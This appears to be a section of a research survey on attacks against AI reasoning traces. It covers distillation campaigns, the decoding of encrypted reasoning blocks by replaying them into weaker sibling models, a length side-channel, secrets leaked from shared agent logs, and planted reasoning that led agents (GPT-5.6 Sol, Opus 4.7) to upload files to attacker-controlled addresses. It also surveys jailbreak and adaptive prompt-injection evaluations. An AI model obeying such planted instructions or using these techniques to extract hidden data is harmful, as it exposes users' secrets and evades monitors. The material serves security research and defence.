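Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic says it attributed the campaigns to them using IP addresses, request metadata and other indicators. The post also argues for export controls on chips, so it is partly a policy document.

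Only some of this activity concerned reasoning traces. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out. Claude would then be acting as the inversion model, producing a plausible reconstruction without anyone needing access to hidden text. Anthropic links more than 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek but doesn't say how many were of this kind. It says Moonshot tried to "extract and reconstruct" Claude's traces in a later phase of its campaign, but doesn't say how or whether the attempt succeeded. It makes no claim about traces in the largest campaign, MiniMax's, which involved over 13 million exchanges aimed at coding and tool use.

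Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini output its full reasoning instead of the usual summary. Google calls this "reasoning trace coercion". According to SecurityBrief UK, a technology news site, Google also claims that its systems recognised the activity in real time and protected the internal traces. Neither account gives a success rate.

According to Just Security, a law and policy site, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically harvested its models' outputs. That description covers outputs in general and doesn't mention hidden reasoning. Just Security also writes that all three Chinese developers extracted Claude's chain-of-thought processes, which is a stronger claim than Anthropic makes in its post.

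The companies' defences are better suited to some of these methods than to others. Anthropic says it looks for coordinated accounts, large volumes of repetitive prompts, and attempts to elicit chains of thought. Checking for elicitation attempts could catch REP or EchoCoT, which require prompting for reasoning in some form, but trace inversion uses no such prompts. Its 10,000 queries to GPT-5.4 mini were ordinary mathematics, science and programming questions from a public dataset, and a single customer could plausibly have sent them for a legitimate test.

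## Encrypted reasoning blocks replayed into weaker models

EchoCoT requires the target model to write out its own reasoning, which a provider can train it to refuse. Panfilov and colleagues instead used the encrypted copies of hidden reasoning that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google send to API customers. In early July 2026, they gave these copies to cheaper models from the same companies. Those models could read the copies and were easier to jailbreak, and they wrote out the reasoning in their visible answers.

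The attack needed only an ordinary account, and it worked on reasoning from other people's sessions. By August, the original method had stopped working on the providers' own APIs, but the providers still use the basic design, in which customers hold reasoning that only the server can decrypt.

### What the encryption protects

Encrypted blocks let a provider continue a conversation that it hasn't stored, without showing the reasoning to the customer.

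No provider had published the details of its encryption by July 2026. Panfilov and colleagues describe the blocks as authenticated encryption with associated data, a standard technique. The server holds a secret key K and turns the reasoning r into a ciphertext C and an authentication tag T:

(C, T) = Encrypt_K(N, A, r)

N is a nonce, a value that the server should use only once. A is the associated data, such as the name of the model, which the tag protects against changes but doesn't hide. When the block comes back, the server computes

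Decrypt_K(N, A, C, T) = r if the tag is valid, and an error otherwise

Without K, a customer can't read r, and any change to the block makes the tag invalid. But the tag doesn't depend on where the client sends the block, so it is still valid in a different conversation. An attacker can therefore pass the check by copying the whole block unchanged, in what cryptographers call a replay attack.

A server can prevent replays by including the user and the conversation in A and checking them against each new request. The providers apparently didn't do this, so a valid tag proved that the provider's server had made the block, but not that the block belonged to this customer or conversation.

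### Matthew Green's earlier disclosure

The cryptographer Matthew Green (not the Green of *Leaky Thoughts*) had already reported the problem to OpenAI and Anthropic. He described it in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, a May 2026 post on the blog Cryptography Engineering. Both companies' servers rejected any block he had tampered with, but accepted unaltered blocks in other sessions and other accounts. At OpenAI, he could also move blocks between models. He concluded that each company was probably using a single key for all its customers.

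A server can accept a block without the model using it, so Green also looked for signs that the model had read the contents. In one test, GPT-5.5 reasoned about a social security number. When he replayed the block in a new session on a different account, the number appeared in the answer even though he hadn't asked for it. But most replays had no visible effect. If he had told the model in the first session to keep the data secret, it mostly kept the data secret in the second session too, and he never found a reliable way to extract the contents.

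He also found a leak that doesn't involve replaying encrypted blocks. He gave a model a secret number and had it do a short calculation if a particular bit of the number was 0 and a long one if it was 1. The visible answer was the same either way, but the long calculation produced a larger encrypted block and a slower response. An attacker can therefore learn a secret one bit at a time from the length of the reasoning, without being able to read it.

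This technique did not extract the companies' own hidden instructions, because the API doesn't add any. The models invented plausible instructions when pressed, so looking convincing is not good evidence that extracted text is real.

According to the Cryptography Engineering post, OpenAI told Green that it couldn't reproduce his results. Anthropic saw no security implications but said it might add a warning for developers to its documentation. Panfilov and colleagues attribute Anthropic's view to the providers in general, although the post reports a different objection from OpenAI.

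### Compatibility across sessions, users and models

Panfilov and colleagues extended Green's work and distinguished three forms of compatibility by what can change between a block's creation and its replay.

| Form | What the server accepts | What an attacker can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-session | A block from another conversation, or from another point in the same one | Invent a conversation history, or have a model copy out an old block |
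| Cross-user | A block from another customer's account | Read secrets in shared logs, or plant instructions in a log that someone else resumes |
| Cross-model | A block from a different model | Decode a strong model's reasoning with a weaker one |

A first-party attacker, who generates the reasoning on their own account, needs the blocks to work across sessions and models. A third-party attacker also needs them to work across users, because the blocks come from or end up in someone else's account.

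Compatibility across models varied by company in July 2026. Google's Gemini 3 models could all read one another's blocks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models could read blocks from one another and from older models, but the older models couldn't read theirs. Claude models could read one another's blocks, with one exception. Blocks from Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model in the test, could be read only by Fable 5. Anthropic could therefore already isolate a model's reasoning, but had done so for only one of the six models tested.

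### Decoding by a weaker sibling

The first-party attacker asks the strong model an ordinary question and saves the encrypted reasoning block. They then send the block to a weaker model as though it were that model's own earlier reasoning, along with a jailbreak that makes the weaker model copy the reasoning into its answer. The server decrypts the block, as it would in any normal conversation.

Training the strong model to keep its reasoning private doesn't prevent this attack, and neither does monitoring it for extraction attempts, because the request to reveal the reasoning goes to the weaker model. The attack is black-box, since the attacker reads only normal API output and submits only user text and a genuine encrypted block. It requires a provider that returns these blocks and a weaker model that will accept them and copy out the reasoning they contain.

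That last requirement made the attack much easier at Anthropic than at OpenAI. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the decoder, a single fixed prompt worked for every source model in the main test. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the weakest OpenAI model that could read all the blocks, the researchers needed different prompts for different blocks, repeated attempts and ways around the model's safeguards. For Google, they used Gemini Robotics 1.6 as the decoder.

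### How accurate the decoded reasoning was

The researchers had no true traces to compare with the decoded text, so they compared lengths. They gave each source model 120 programming problems from Codeforces, a competition site, and calculated

length ratio = tokens in the decoded text / reasoning tokens reported by the API

In an account published by Snyk, a security company that contributed to the project, Panfilov and colleagues report that the median ratio of decoded to reported trace length was 1.00 for all three providers. Between 82% and 89% of the decoded traces were within 5% of the reported length. EchoCoT matched the reported length much less often, though on different questions.

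To avoid relying on a different tokeniser, the researchers sent the decoded text back to the source model as input and used the API's token count.

A matching length doesn't prove that the words match, because a decoder could paraphrase a sentence or miscopy a number without changing the length much. Still, a model making up its own solution would be unlikely to match the length on more than 80% of problems. The test also provides little evidence about very long traces, because the researchers limited the output to 12,000 tokens and the longest traces reached that limit.

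The best evidence that the decoder copied real text comes from the study of shared logs described below. The researchers recovered 704 distinct pieces of sensitive information from genuine user sessions, and 640 of them also appeared elsewhere in the same session's log. If the decoder received only the encrypted block, as in the paper's main example, it could hardly have guessed someone's API key or email address. These matches show that many passages were authentic, but not that whole traces were complete.

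The decoded text was about five times as long as the summaries that customers normally see, and it gave the researchers a rare chance to check those summaries. In 9 of 18 traces from Opus 4.8 on competition mathematics, the model stated the answer before deriving it. In eight of these cases, the summary also gave the answer first. In the ninth, it left out a phrase showing that the model was checking an answer it already had, so the calculation looked like an independent solution. Eighteen traces are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they show that summaries can mislead an attacker or a safety researcher who relies on them.

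### What it would cost, and what a competitor would gain

Panfilov and colleagues estimate that decoding 10,000 traces with Haiku 4.5 would cost about $720, assuming 12,000 tokens of input and 12,000 of output for each trace. That is 120 million tokens in each direction. The estimate is correct if Haiku costs $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens:

120 × $1 + 120 × $5 = $720

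This price covers only the decoding. A first-party attacker also has to pay for the stronger model to generate the reasoning, while someone who collects blocks from public logs gets them for free. Failed attempts would add to the cost, especially with a decoder that complies as rarely as GPT-5.6 Luna. Even so, the price would not deter a company that wanted to train a competing model.

It is less clear that the company would need the real traces. Panfilov and colleagues argue that full reasoning is much better training material than answers alone, but they didn't train a model on the traces they recovered. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) did so in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, using a variant of the replay attack to get full traces from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini. For comparison, they had a small model write approximate traces from the answers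 and summaries that the API returns to every customer. This resembles trace inversion but doesn't require training the model that writes the traces.

The researchers trained one copy of a base model on the full traces and another on the approximate ones. They then trained both copies with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and the training reinforces its correct solutions. The two copies scored similarly in mathematics afterward. In a related test with open models, the full traces produced a better model at first, but the advantage almost disappeared after reinforcement learning.

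These results suggest that replaying blocks gives a competitor little that it couldn't get from summaries. But the experiments covered only mathematics and student models with at most 3 billion parameters, and a leading developer would train a far larger model. Real traces might matter more for long tasks with tools, where a summary leaves out more of the work.

Panfilov and colleagues also used decoded reasoning to look for signs that open models had already learned from proprietary ones. They began the reasoning of Kimi K3, an open model from Moonshot AI, with the first 1% of an Opus 4.8 trace. On 15 science and mathematics problems, the overlap between Kimi's visible answers and Opus's rose from 0.160 to 0.305 on a scale from 0 to 1. Another open model, Inkling, showed no significant change, and neither did Kimi when given Inkling's reasoning. Kimi therefore responds unusually strongly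 to Claude's reasoning, but the researchers say this can't establish distillation. Kimi could, for example, have picked up the style from Claude's ordinary answers.

### Secrets in shared logs

The encrypted blocks in published agent logs contain the real reasoning text, which someone looking for secrets needs. Developers can remove passwords from the visible part of a log before sharing it, but they can't remove them from the encrypted blocks.

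Panfilov and colleagues collected 6,708 such sessions from GitHub and Hugging Face and decoded 315,320 blocks. They describe the collection as covering Claude, GPT and Gemini, but all the decoded blocks in their breakdown come from GPT models (237,209) or Claude models (78,111), so the results concern only OpenAI and Anthropic.

A language model first flagged 27,165 blocks that might contain something sensitive. A second, stricter check removed placeholders, variable names and other false alarms, leaving 1,028 blocks with at least one real sensitive item. That is 0.3% of all blocks, but a session contained 47 blocks on average, and 328 sessions (4.9%) leaked something sensitive.

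The paper gives several totals for the items recovered. They differ because some include benchmark sessions, in which the agent worked with invented people and accounts, and because the headline figures leave out some categories. Adding up the categories in the paper's appendix gives these totals, with duplicates removed:

| Type of item | All sessions | Without benchmark sessions | Found only in the reasoning |
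|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 367 | 204 | 13 |
| Credentials | 182 | 126 | 16 |
| Technical identifiers | 363 | 351 | 30 |
| Other | 29 | 23 | 5 |
| Total | 941 | 704 | 64 |

The widely quoted figures of 367 pieces of personal information and 182 credentials therefore include benchmark data. The paper's total of 912 is the sum of the first three rows. The 704 items from genuine user sessions include 279 file or repository paths, which are much less sensitive than passwords. The most serious finds from those sessions were 62 API keys, 33 passwords, 24 access tokens and 7 private keys.

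Most of these secrets were already visible in the log, so an attacker could have found them without decoding anything. Of the 704 items, 64 appeared only in the reasoning, and 11 of those were API keys. The count of 64 may be slightly too high, because a key decoded with one wrong character wouldn't match its visible copy and could be counted as a new secret.

Panfilov and colleagues reply with a strong argument that the overlap doesn't matter, because all 62 keys would still have been in the encrypted blocks even if the users had cleaned up the visible text. Cleaning up can even cause the leak. When a user asked an agent to remove sensitive data from a project, the agent often listed the data in its hidden reasoning first.

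The count could be wrong in either direction. The second check covered only 6,950 of the 27,165 flagged blocks, so the rest may contain real secrets. But the checking model had instructions to count any well-formed credential, even one that the user described as expired or only for testing. The researchers deleted the secrets after classifying them and don't report whether any still worked. The 4.9% includes benchmark sessions, so it isn't an estimate of how often real users leak secrets. The researchers expect private logs to contain more secrets than public ones, which seems likely, but they had no private logs to test.

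### Harmful reasoning and planted instructions

The other two attacks are demonstrations rather than measurements. In the first, the researchers adapted a HarmBench request about car theft so that Opus 4.8 would think about the subject at length but give only harmless advice in its answer. The visible answer contained advice for car makers on improving security, while the decoded reasoning covered which cars were easy to steal and why.

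This is a first-party attack, because the attacker wrote the request and decoded the result. It exploits the fact that developers train models to keep harmful information out of their answers, but are often reluctant to train the reasoning the same way because that could make the reasoning less honest. A single example about car theft, much of it common knowledge, doesn't show that the method would yield information that is both dangerous and hard to find. Showing that would require decoding the reasoning for a set of harmful requests and having experts judge it.

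The demonstration of planted instructions is more worrying. An attacker can't write a valid block directly, but can give a model an instruction, let it reason about that instruction, and save the block that the server returns. The attacker then controls much of the block's content without breaking the encryption.

Panfilov and colleagues had o4-mini reason about a supposed rule to back up every presentation file to an outside address. They put the resulting block into a session with GPT-5.6 Sol and asked for a script to edit a slide. The script edited the slide and uploaded the presentation to that address. Sol apparently treated the block as its own earlier reasoning, much as models do with the forged text in CoT Forgery, except that this block was in the place reserved for reasoning.

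The next version was more realistic and used a long log from PostTrainBench, a benchmark in which agents train other models. A block inserted near the end of the log contained Haiku 4.5's reasoning about sending research notes to an outside server. When Opus 4.7 continued the session, it uploaded the notes after every change.

The attacker would publish the poisoned log and wait for someone to resume it. People have reason to resume published logs because long agent runs are expensive to repeat, but this is far less common than reading a web page. The researchers give no success rates and don't report trying the same instructions in visible text, so the experiments show that planted reasoning can work, but not that it works better than ordinary prompt injection. The clear advantage of planted reasoning is that neither the victim nor a monitor that reads the visible conversation can see it.

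### Fixes and their costs

The most complete fix is to keep the reasoning on the server and give the client only a random identifier. The client then has nothing to replay into a different model, provided the server also checks who is asking. But the provider has to store the reasoning for every open conversation, which costs money and complicates the API. Storing it also conflicts with some customers' zero-data-retention arrangements.

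If the client keeps the blocks, the provider can tie each one to its user by adding an account identifier to the associated data. The check adds little work because the server already has the sending account's identifier and only has to compare it with the one in the block. This stops strangers from decoding other people's logs, but not first-party attackers, who use their own accounts.

Tying a block to its conversation is harder. Panfilov and colleagues propose adding a value to each block that depends on the one before it. With r_n for the reasoning in block n, the next block's associated data would contain

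a_(n+1) = H(user ∥ session ∥ H(r_n ∥ salt₂) ∥ salt₁)

Here ∥ joins values, the salts are extra values mixed into the calculation, and H is a hash function, which turns any input into a short fingerprint. The server recalculates the fingerprint when the block comes back. If someone has moved the block to another conversation or removed the block before it, the fingerprints don't match.

This also hinders honest customers who want to start two branches from the same conversation, shorten a long history to save tokens, or switch to a cheaper model halfway through. The researchers suggest a tree of fingerprints that would let the server check the remaining parts of a shortened conversation. They acknowledge that an attacker could still replay an entire conversation in its original order, though this takes more work than reusing a single block.

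They also recommend that a server never accept the same block twice. Taken literally, this would break ordinary conversations, because the client has to resend earlier blocks with each request. The server would also need to keep a record of the blocks it had seen, and the blocks were given to the client partly to avoid that kind of storage.

A provider could instead stop weaker models from reading stronger models' blocks. This would prevent the decoding attack described here, but it would not stop attackers from planting instructions, since in both demonstrations a weaker model produced the block and a stronger one read it. Preventing planted instructions requires a check on the user or the conversation.

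These changes protect blocks that are already public only if the provider also stops accepting those blocks, for example by retiring the old keys. Retiring the keys would also prevent customers from resuming old sessions with their reasoning intact. Developers can avoid the problem by deleting every encrypted block from their logs before publishing them. Panfilov and colleagues advise anyone who has already shared logs containing encrypted blocks to treat the secrets in them as exposed.

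Even with perfect binding, an attacker can still try to make the model repeat its earlier reasoning in the same conversation, as EchoCoT does, because the model has to read that reasoning to continue. Encryption also leaves the length of the block visible, and Matthew Green was able to recover secrets from the length alone.

### Whether the attacks still work

Panfilov and colleagues told the providers about the attacks before publishing. All of them acknowledged the report, and the researchers could then no longer repeat the attacks. According to Snyk, the providers now mix information about the session into the block, so that it is valid only in its original conversation and for the model that produced it.

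The November 2026 documentation from OpenAI and Anthropic confirms much of this, but the rules it describes are looser. Some models can still read reasoning from weaker ones, and Anthropic describes restricting reasoning blocks to the original account for its newest models only. Blocks from older models may also be protected from use by other accounts, because a provider may have protections it doesn't document.

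The fixes also didn't reach every access route at once. By the time Javaheri and colleagues ran their experiments, Google had blocked the attack on Gemini, but a variant still recovered full traces from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini. The researchers apparently used Microsoft's Azure service, which sells access to both models. A provider that changes its own API therefore also has to make sure its resellers apply the same checks.

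Li, W and colleagues (2026) make a much bolder claim in *Feyospace-v1*, a preprint by a seven-person team that trains open models for cybersecurity. They report recovering 92.8% of hidden traces from the three providers before new defences arrived on 21 August 2026, and afterwards 67% of traces shorter than 4,096 tokens and 39% of longer ones. If this is true, the providers have made the attack less reliable but haven't stopped it.

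These figures come from the team itself, and no independent test of them appears to have been published. Li and colleagues claim to have recovered more than 90% of Fable 5's traces in August, which is hard to reconcile with the July tests, in which no other Claude model could read Fable 5's blocks. They may have found a different route, but they withhold their newer methods, so outsiders can't repeat the work.

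Li and colleagues' models improved on cybersecurity benchmarks, but the preprint isn't evidence that stolen reasoning makes a better model. They state that they left the recovered traces out of the training data and used them only to study how the models reason. They say this was mainly because they lacked money, but they also doubted the traces' quality. GPT's reasoning varied too much between requests, Gemini's wasn't useful enough, and some of Claude's contained odd patterns that the team suspected were traps for anyone who trained on them.

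## How to write a threat model for an attacker with only API access

In early July 2026, someone with an ordinary account could decode hidden reasoning by replaying encrypted blocks into weaker models. By August, the original method no longer worked on the providers' own APIs. The attacker had black-box access in both months, so describing the access as "black-box" doesn't capture what changed. A threat model therefore has to record details such as which models accept which blocks.

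A threat model sets out what an attacker wants, what they can do and what limits them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) defines three levels of access to a language model: complete knowledge of the model, queries that return output probabilities, and queries that return only the final output. Most attackers with only API access fall between the last two levels. They may not get probabilities, but they often get a token count, a summary of the reasoning or an encrypted block of reasoning along with the answer.

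### What to write down

| Entry | What to record |
|---|---|
| Goal | What the attacker wants (a harmful answer, control of an agent, a secret or training data) and what counts as success |
| Endpoint | Model version, seller, settings and date |
| Returned fields | Everything in the response, including token counts, summaries, encrypted blocks, raw traces, output probabilities and reasons for a refusal |
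| Write access | User text, third-party content, prefill, returned blocks or the trace itself |
| Sibling models | Which of the provider's other models accept the same blocks, in which direction and across which accounts |
| Surrogates | Models the attacker can observe that reason like the target |
| Query budget | Calls to the target, calls to other models, number of accounts and money |
| Timing | Which of these the attacker has at crafting time, and which at attack time |

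Threat models usually describe write access in too little detail. In July 2026, Panfilov and colleagues tested where in a conversation a model would accept an old encrypted block. Every GPT and Gemini model they tested accepted one in the turn it was about to continue, but among Claude models only the 4.5 generation did. A block in an earlier turn worked only on models that keep old reasoning in context, such as Opus 4.8 and the GPT-5.6 series. The client can return encrypted blocks to all of these models, so a threat model also needs to specify where the target model accepts old ones to show which attacks are possible.

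Small changes to the fields an API returns also matter. Panfilov and colleagues checked their decoded text against the reported number of reasoning tokens, which they assumed was exact because providers bill by it. If a provider started rounding that number, an attacker would lose much of this check, even though the trace was hidden before and after the change.

The next step is to list everything the attack uses and mark each item as available, replaceable or missing. An item is replaceable if the attacker lacks it but can use something else instead. Marking an item as replaceable requires evidence, ideally a test of the substitute against the same kind of target.

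### One attack in four deployments

CoT Forgery is a good example because the attacker needs reasoning traces only while crafting the attack, when a second model imitates a few samples of the target's style.

An attacker who runs an open-weights model locally has full access to it, so they can read raw traces and measure how strongly the model's internal state marks a forgery as reasoning before they use it. For example, Ye and colleagues found that in gpt-oss-20b, the presence or absence of a space before one common word changed whether the model represented the text as its own reasoning. But an attacker who controls the machine doesn't need to forge anything, because they can write the trace directly. The local copy is mainly useful for preparing attacks on other deployments. Whether results carry over depends on how closely the copy matches the deployed system, so Ye and colleagues checked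 their local success rates against hosted versions of the same models.

In 2025, Wu and colleagues named xAI's Grok as a commercial API that returns raw reasoning traces. An attacker with this access can ask a few harmless questions and save the reasoning as samples. CoT Forgery doesn't require access to the model's internal state, which the attacker can't see unless the weights are also public. If an attempt fails, the attacker may be able to learn why from the trace.

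**A commercial API that returns summaries and encrypted blocks.** This API doesn't return raw reasoning samples, but the attacker can replace them with reasoning that leaks into visible answers or with samples from a model that reasons in a similar style, as Ye and colleagues did. Summaries are probably a poor substitute because they lose much of the style of real reasoning, and forgeries mostly fail without it. Encrypted blocks were a good source of samples while weaker models would decode them, so this entry in the threat model needs a date.

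An attacker with only API access can still prepare and send the attack, even though the leading closed models could mostly resist it by June 2026. A threat model describes what an attacker can attempt, and testing is needed to measure how often the attack succeeds.

An attacker who reaches an agent only through a web page can write the page but doesn't know whether an agent will read it, what the user will ask for or which model will be running. The attacker also learns nothing from a failed attack. Ye and colleagues matched each forgery to the target model's style, so their success rates against agents are for an attacker who knows or correctly guesses the model.

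The researchers could see much more than this attacker. Their automated judge read the full record of each run, including the model's reasoning, or a summary of the reasoning if the model returned only that.

| What the attacker uses | Local open weights | Hosted, raw traces | Commercial, summaries and blocks | Agent reached by web page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samples of the target's reasoning | Available | Available | Replaceable | Replaceable if the attacker can guess the model |
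| A place for the forged text | Available | Available | Available | Available if the agent opens the page |
| The target's answer | Available | Available | Available | Missing |
| The reason an attempt failed | Available | Often available | Partly replaceable with a summary | Missing, though a test agent may help |

### Two opposite errors

It is a mistake to dismiss an attack because the API hides reasoning traces. This limits what the attacker can read during the attack, but not what they could read while crafting it. H-CoT worked on o3-mini without any of that model's reasoning because the attackers had already collected reasoning from o1. The puzzle attack in *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* did not need any model's reasoning traces.

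The opposite error is to call an attack practical because it worked when the researchers could see the traces. The thought-injection attack on MiniMax-M2.5 often succeeded when Illendula and colleagues used the model's own raw reasoning and its real delimiters. It rarely succeeded when they used another model's reasoning and no delimiters, which is closer to what an attacker could do through a closed API without access to the traces or delimiters.

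Researchers can fix both errors by rerunning the attack through the real endpoint without the trace, using the same number of queries, and reporting both results. A low success rate in the second run doesn't prove that the attack needs the trace, because the researchers may not have tried hard enough to replace it.

### Why fixed attack sets understate the risk

Nasr and colleagues show that testing a defence with weak attacks can be misleading. They took 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero, and designed an attack for each one. Some attacks used gradients or reinforcement learning, and others used a language model to repeatedly rewrite the most successful prompts. More than 500 people also took part in an online red-teaming competition. The attack success rate rose above 90% for most of the defences.

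One defence, MetaSecAlign, trains a model to ignore injected instructions. Its reported attack success rate was 2% on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents use tools while an attacker controls some of the data they read. The search attack raised this rate to 96%. It also raised the rate from as little as 1% to above 95% against two defences that change the prompt to emphasise the user's task.

Nasr and colleagues blame the original tests. Developers often build a defence using known attacks, then test it on similar ones. A real attacker looks for something the developers didn't anticipate, so good results on old attacks can reflect familiarity with those attacks more than general resistance.

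*Self-ReSET* used published H-CoT prompts as a fixed test, so passing it shows only that a model resisted those particular prompts. Reports that closed models now resist CoT Forgery have the same limit, unless someone has tried new forgeries written to get around what the models learned. Ye and colleagues themselves expect safety training to teach models to flag the known pattern without fixing the underlying confusion.

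The figures from *The Attacker Moves Second* aren't estimates of what an API-only attacker would achieve. The researchers assumed plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. For defences that filter inputs, their search also received the filter's confidence score, which a real service would rarely return. Between them, the many human participants succeeded in every one of a selected set of scenarios, compared with 69% for the search, but that result doesn't show what one person could do alone.

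### Adaptive tests with realistic feedback

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an attacker who, much like someone who writes a web page, can post content that an agent will read but doesn't know the user's request or which defence is running. The attacker finds out about an attack's result only if it succeeds. For example, someone who redirects payments to their own account can count the payments that arrive but not the attempts that failed.

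Because the attacker can't tailor the text to each user, the researchers scored an injection x by how many different user requests it worked on:

S(x) = Σ_(c in C) 1[the agent does what the attacker wants in case c]

C is the set of user requests that lead the agent to read the same content. A language model used the scores of earlier injections to guess what kind of defence was active, then wrote a new injection. It did this six times and kept the best injection. The revisions were few, but each required running the agent on every request in C. A real attacker would have to wait for users to make those requests, or build a similar agent to practise on.

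Even with so little feedback, the attack did much better than AgentDojo's fixed one against several filters. For agents running on GPT-4o-mini, the results were:

| Defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard (filter) | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter (filter) | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| ProtectAI (filter) | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DRIFT (restricts the agent's actions) | 2.6% | 6.4% |

Nasr and colleagues had also tested PIGuard and succeeded 71% of the time when their attacker could see the filter's score. The two studies differ in other ways, so feedback may not explain the whole difference between 28% and 71%. But readers can't interpret any of the three PIGuard figures without a description of the attacker.

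The user's request also made a big difference. With PIGuard in place, the adaptive attack succeeded 54.2% of the time when the user told the agent to follow instructions in outside content, such as the tasks on a to-do list, and 17.3% of the time when the user specified the action and all its details. A threat model for an agent should therefore include what its users typically ask for. The agent in the CoT Forgery test only had to summarise a page, so those results may not apply to agents with more freedom.

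Some defences held up well against adaptive attackers in these tests. Progent, DRIFT and ROPE limit what an agent may do instead of trying to recognise malicious text, and attacks against them succeeded at most 11% of the time, whatever the type of request. However, DRIFT reduced the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed, by 25 percentage points on Claude Haiku 4.5 and by 18 on GPT-4o-mini. Progent and ROPE never reduced it by more than 7 points.

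*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a similar gap between fixed and adaptive tests. On Qwen3-4B, the best fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, compared with 41.8% for the best adaptive attack. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the gap was 11.5 points.

### Comparing attacks under the same limits

Adaptive testing shows whether a defence can fail, but not which of two attacks is stronger. That comparison requires both attackers to have the same limits. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2024) compared five attacks on ten open models under one set of rules. The attacker sends a single message and can't use prefill, remove the developer's instructions or change the chat format. These rules would exclude any attack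 that writes directly into the trace.

The message also has to look somewhat like real text. The researchers counted how often pairs of neighbouring tokens occur in a collection of a trillion tokens. If C counts occurrences, the estimated probability of token w_n after the one before it is

P(w_n | w_(n−1)) = C(w_(n−1), w_n) / C(w_(n−1))

with a small correction for pairs that never occur. The perplexity of eight tokens in a row is then

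PPL = (Π_(n=2 to 8) 1 / P(w_n | w_(n−1)))^(1/7)

Rare combinations give high values. The filter blocks a message if any such stretch reaches 38,276, a limit that lets through 99.9% of natural text.

Without the filter, the original version of the strongest attack, a random search called PRS, succeeded 89% of the time on average. The filter blocked most of its prompts, so a test with only those prompts would have made the filter look excellent. When Boreiko and colleagues changed the search to avoid rare pairs, it succeeded 82% of the time with the filter. PAIR, whose prompts already read like normal English, succeeded 13% of the time with or without the filter.

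An attacker with only API access may not be able to use PRS, though, because it keeps a change only if that improves a score computed from the model's output probabilities, which many APIs don't return. The filter would probably also do little against forged reasoning, because a language model writes that reasoning in mostly ordinary words.

Boreiko and colleagues also counted the computation that each attack used. That is difficult for closed models, because outsiders don't know how much computation a query takes. He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, instead gave 11 attacks the same number of calls to the target. Every black-box attack has to call the target, anyone can count the calls, and too many suspicious ones can get an account suspended. With G = 1 if the judge counts a reply as harmful and 0 otherwise, the success rate for n requests and a budget of B calls per request is

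ASR@B = (1/n) × Σ_i max_(b ≤ B) G(x_i, y_(i,b))

The number of calls an attacker can make can change which attack succeeds more often. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, TAP, an attack that uses a language model to search for prompts, succeeded on 60.5% of requests within 5 calls, while Best-of-N, which tries random variations of the request, succeeded on 43.5%. Within 100 calls, Best-of-N succeeded on 96.0% and TAP on 91.5%.

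CodeAttack's eight fixed templates succeeded on 90.7% of requests on average across five models, while PAIR succeeded on 60.8% with up to 100 calls. This doesn't contradict Nasr and colleagues, because a fixed attack can be very effective against a model that hasn't been adapted to resist it and still be a poor test of a defence whose developers already know about the attack.

An attacker who receives a reasoning trace with every refusal can learn more from 20 calls than one who receives only "I can't help with that." Comparisons of attacks that use reasoning should therefore hold the returned fields constant, as well as the call budget. *Fair ASR* includes no tests with traces or summaries, so adding them would be a natural extension.

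Other work from 2026 sets the limits differently. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) gives the attacker control of only the user's prompt and allows the same number of queries for every attack in a category. This suits chat jailbreaks but excludes attacks through web pages. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) keeps each attack's original settings to reproduce published results faithfully, and reports token use alongside the success rate. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates what an attacker would spend, in dollars, to find a reusable jailbreak. This accounts for a model with ten unrelated weaknesses being cheaper to break than one with ten versions of the same weakness.

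### Whether providers should hide reasoning traces

The case for hiding traces is strongest when the attacker wants the trace itself. Wu and colleagues point to secrets and dangerous instructions that appear in a trace but not in the answer. Panfilov and colleagues say the providers' other main reason is that competitors could collect visible traces in bulk to train their own models. They add that visible reasoning could reveal how a model's refusals work.

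Hiding traces offers less protection against attackers who use reasoning only to prepare something else, because they can often use old samples, another model's traces or ordinary answers instead.

Security researchers usually avoid relying on secrecy and assume that an attacker knows how a system works. Nasr and colleagues do the same. One defence they broke, MELON, compares an agent's normal behaviour with its behaviour on a hidden dummy task. Their attack succeeded 76% of the time without knowing about the task, and 95% when the attacker knew how the defence worked. Secrecy helped a little but did not make the system safe. Hiding a model's reasoning may similarly fail to protect a model that is otherwise easy to manipulate.

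When a provider hides the reasoning, users can't read what they are billed for, so they have to trust the token count. Panfilov and colleagues point out that users also can't check encrypted blocks for secrets before sharing a session. Nor can they check for planted instructions before resuming someone else's session. A provider could reduce these risks without displaying the reasoning, for example by scanning a block on request and warning the user if it contains a credential.

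The main problem for auditors is that a summary of the reasoning trace can leave out evidence they need. Panfilov and colleagues found a misleading summary by decoding the full trace, but an auditor with an ordinary account could not have noticed that it was misleading. When Ye and colleagues tested agents based on closed models, their judge also had to rely on summaries.

Hidden traces also make it harder for outside researchers to check what companies report. Wu and colleagues complain that OpenAI gave few details of how it made its models reason for longer, so they had to test the idea on smaller open models with their own method. They could examine those models' traces, but their results don't show how OpenAI's models would have behaved. Visible traces from OpenAI's models would have helped here, but some other research, such as the internal measurements behind the role-confusion theory,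 requires a model's weights.

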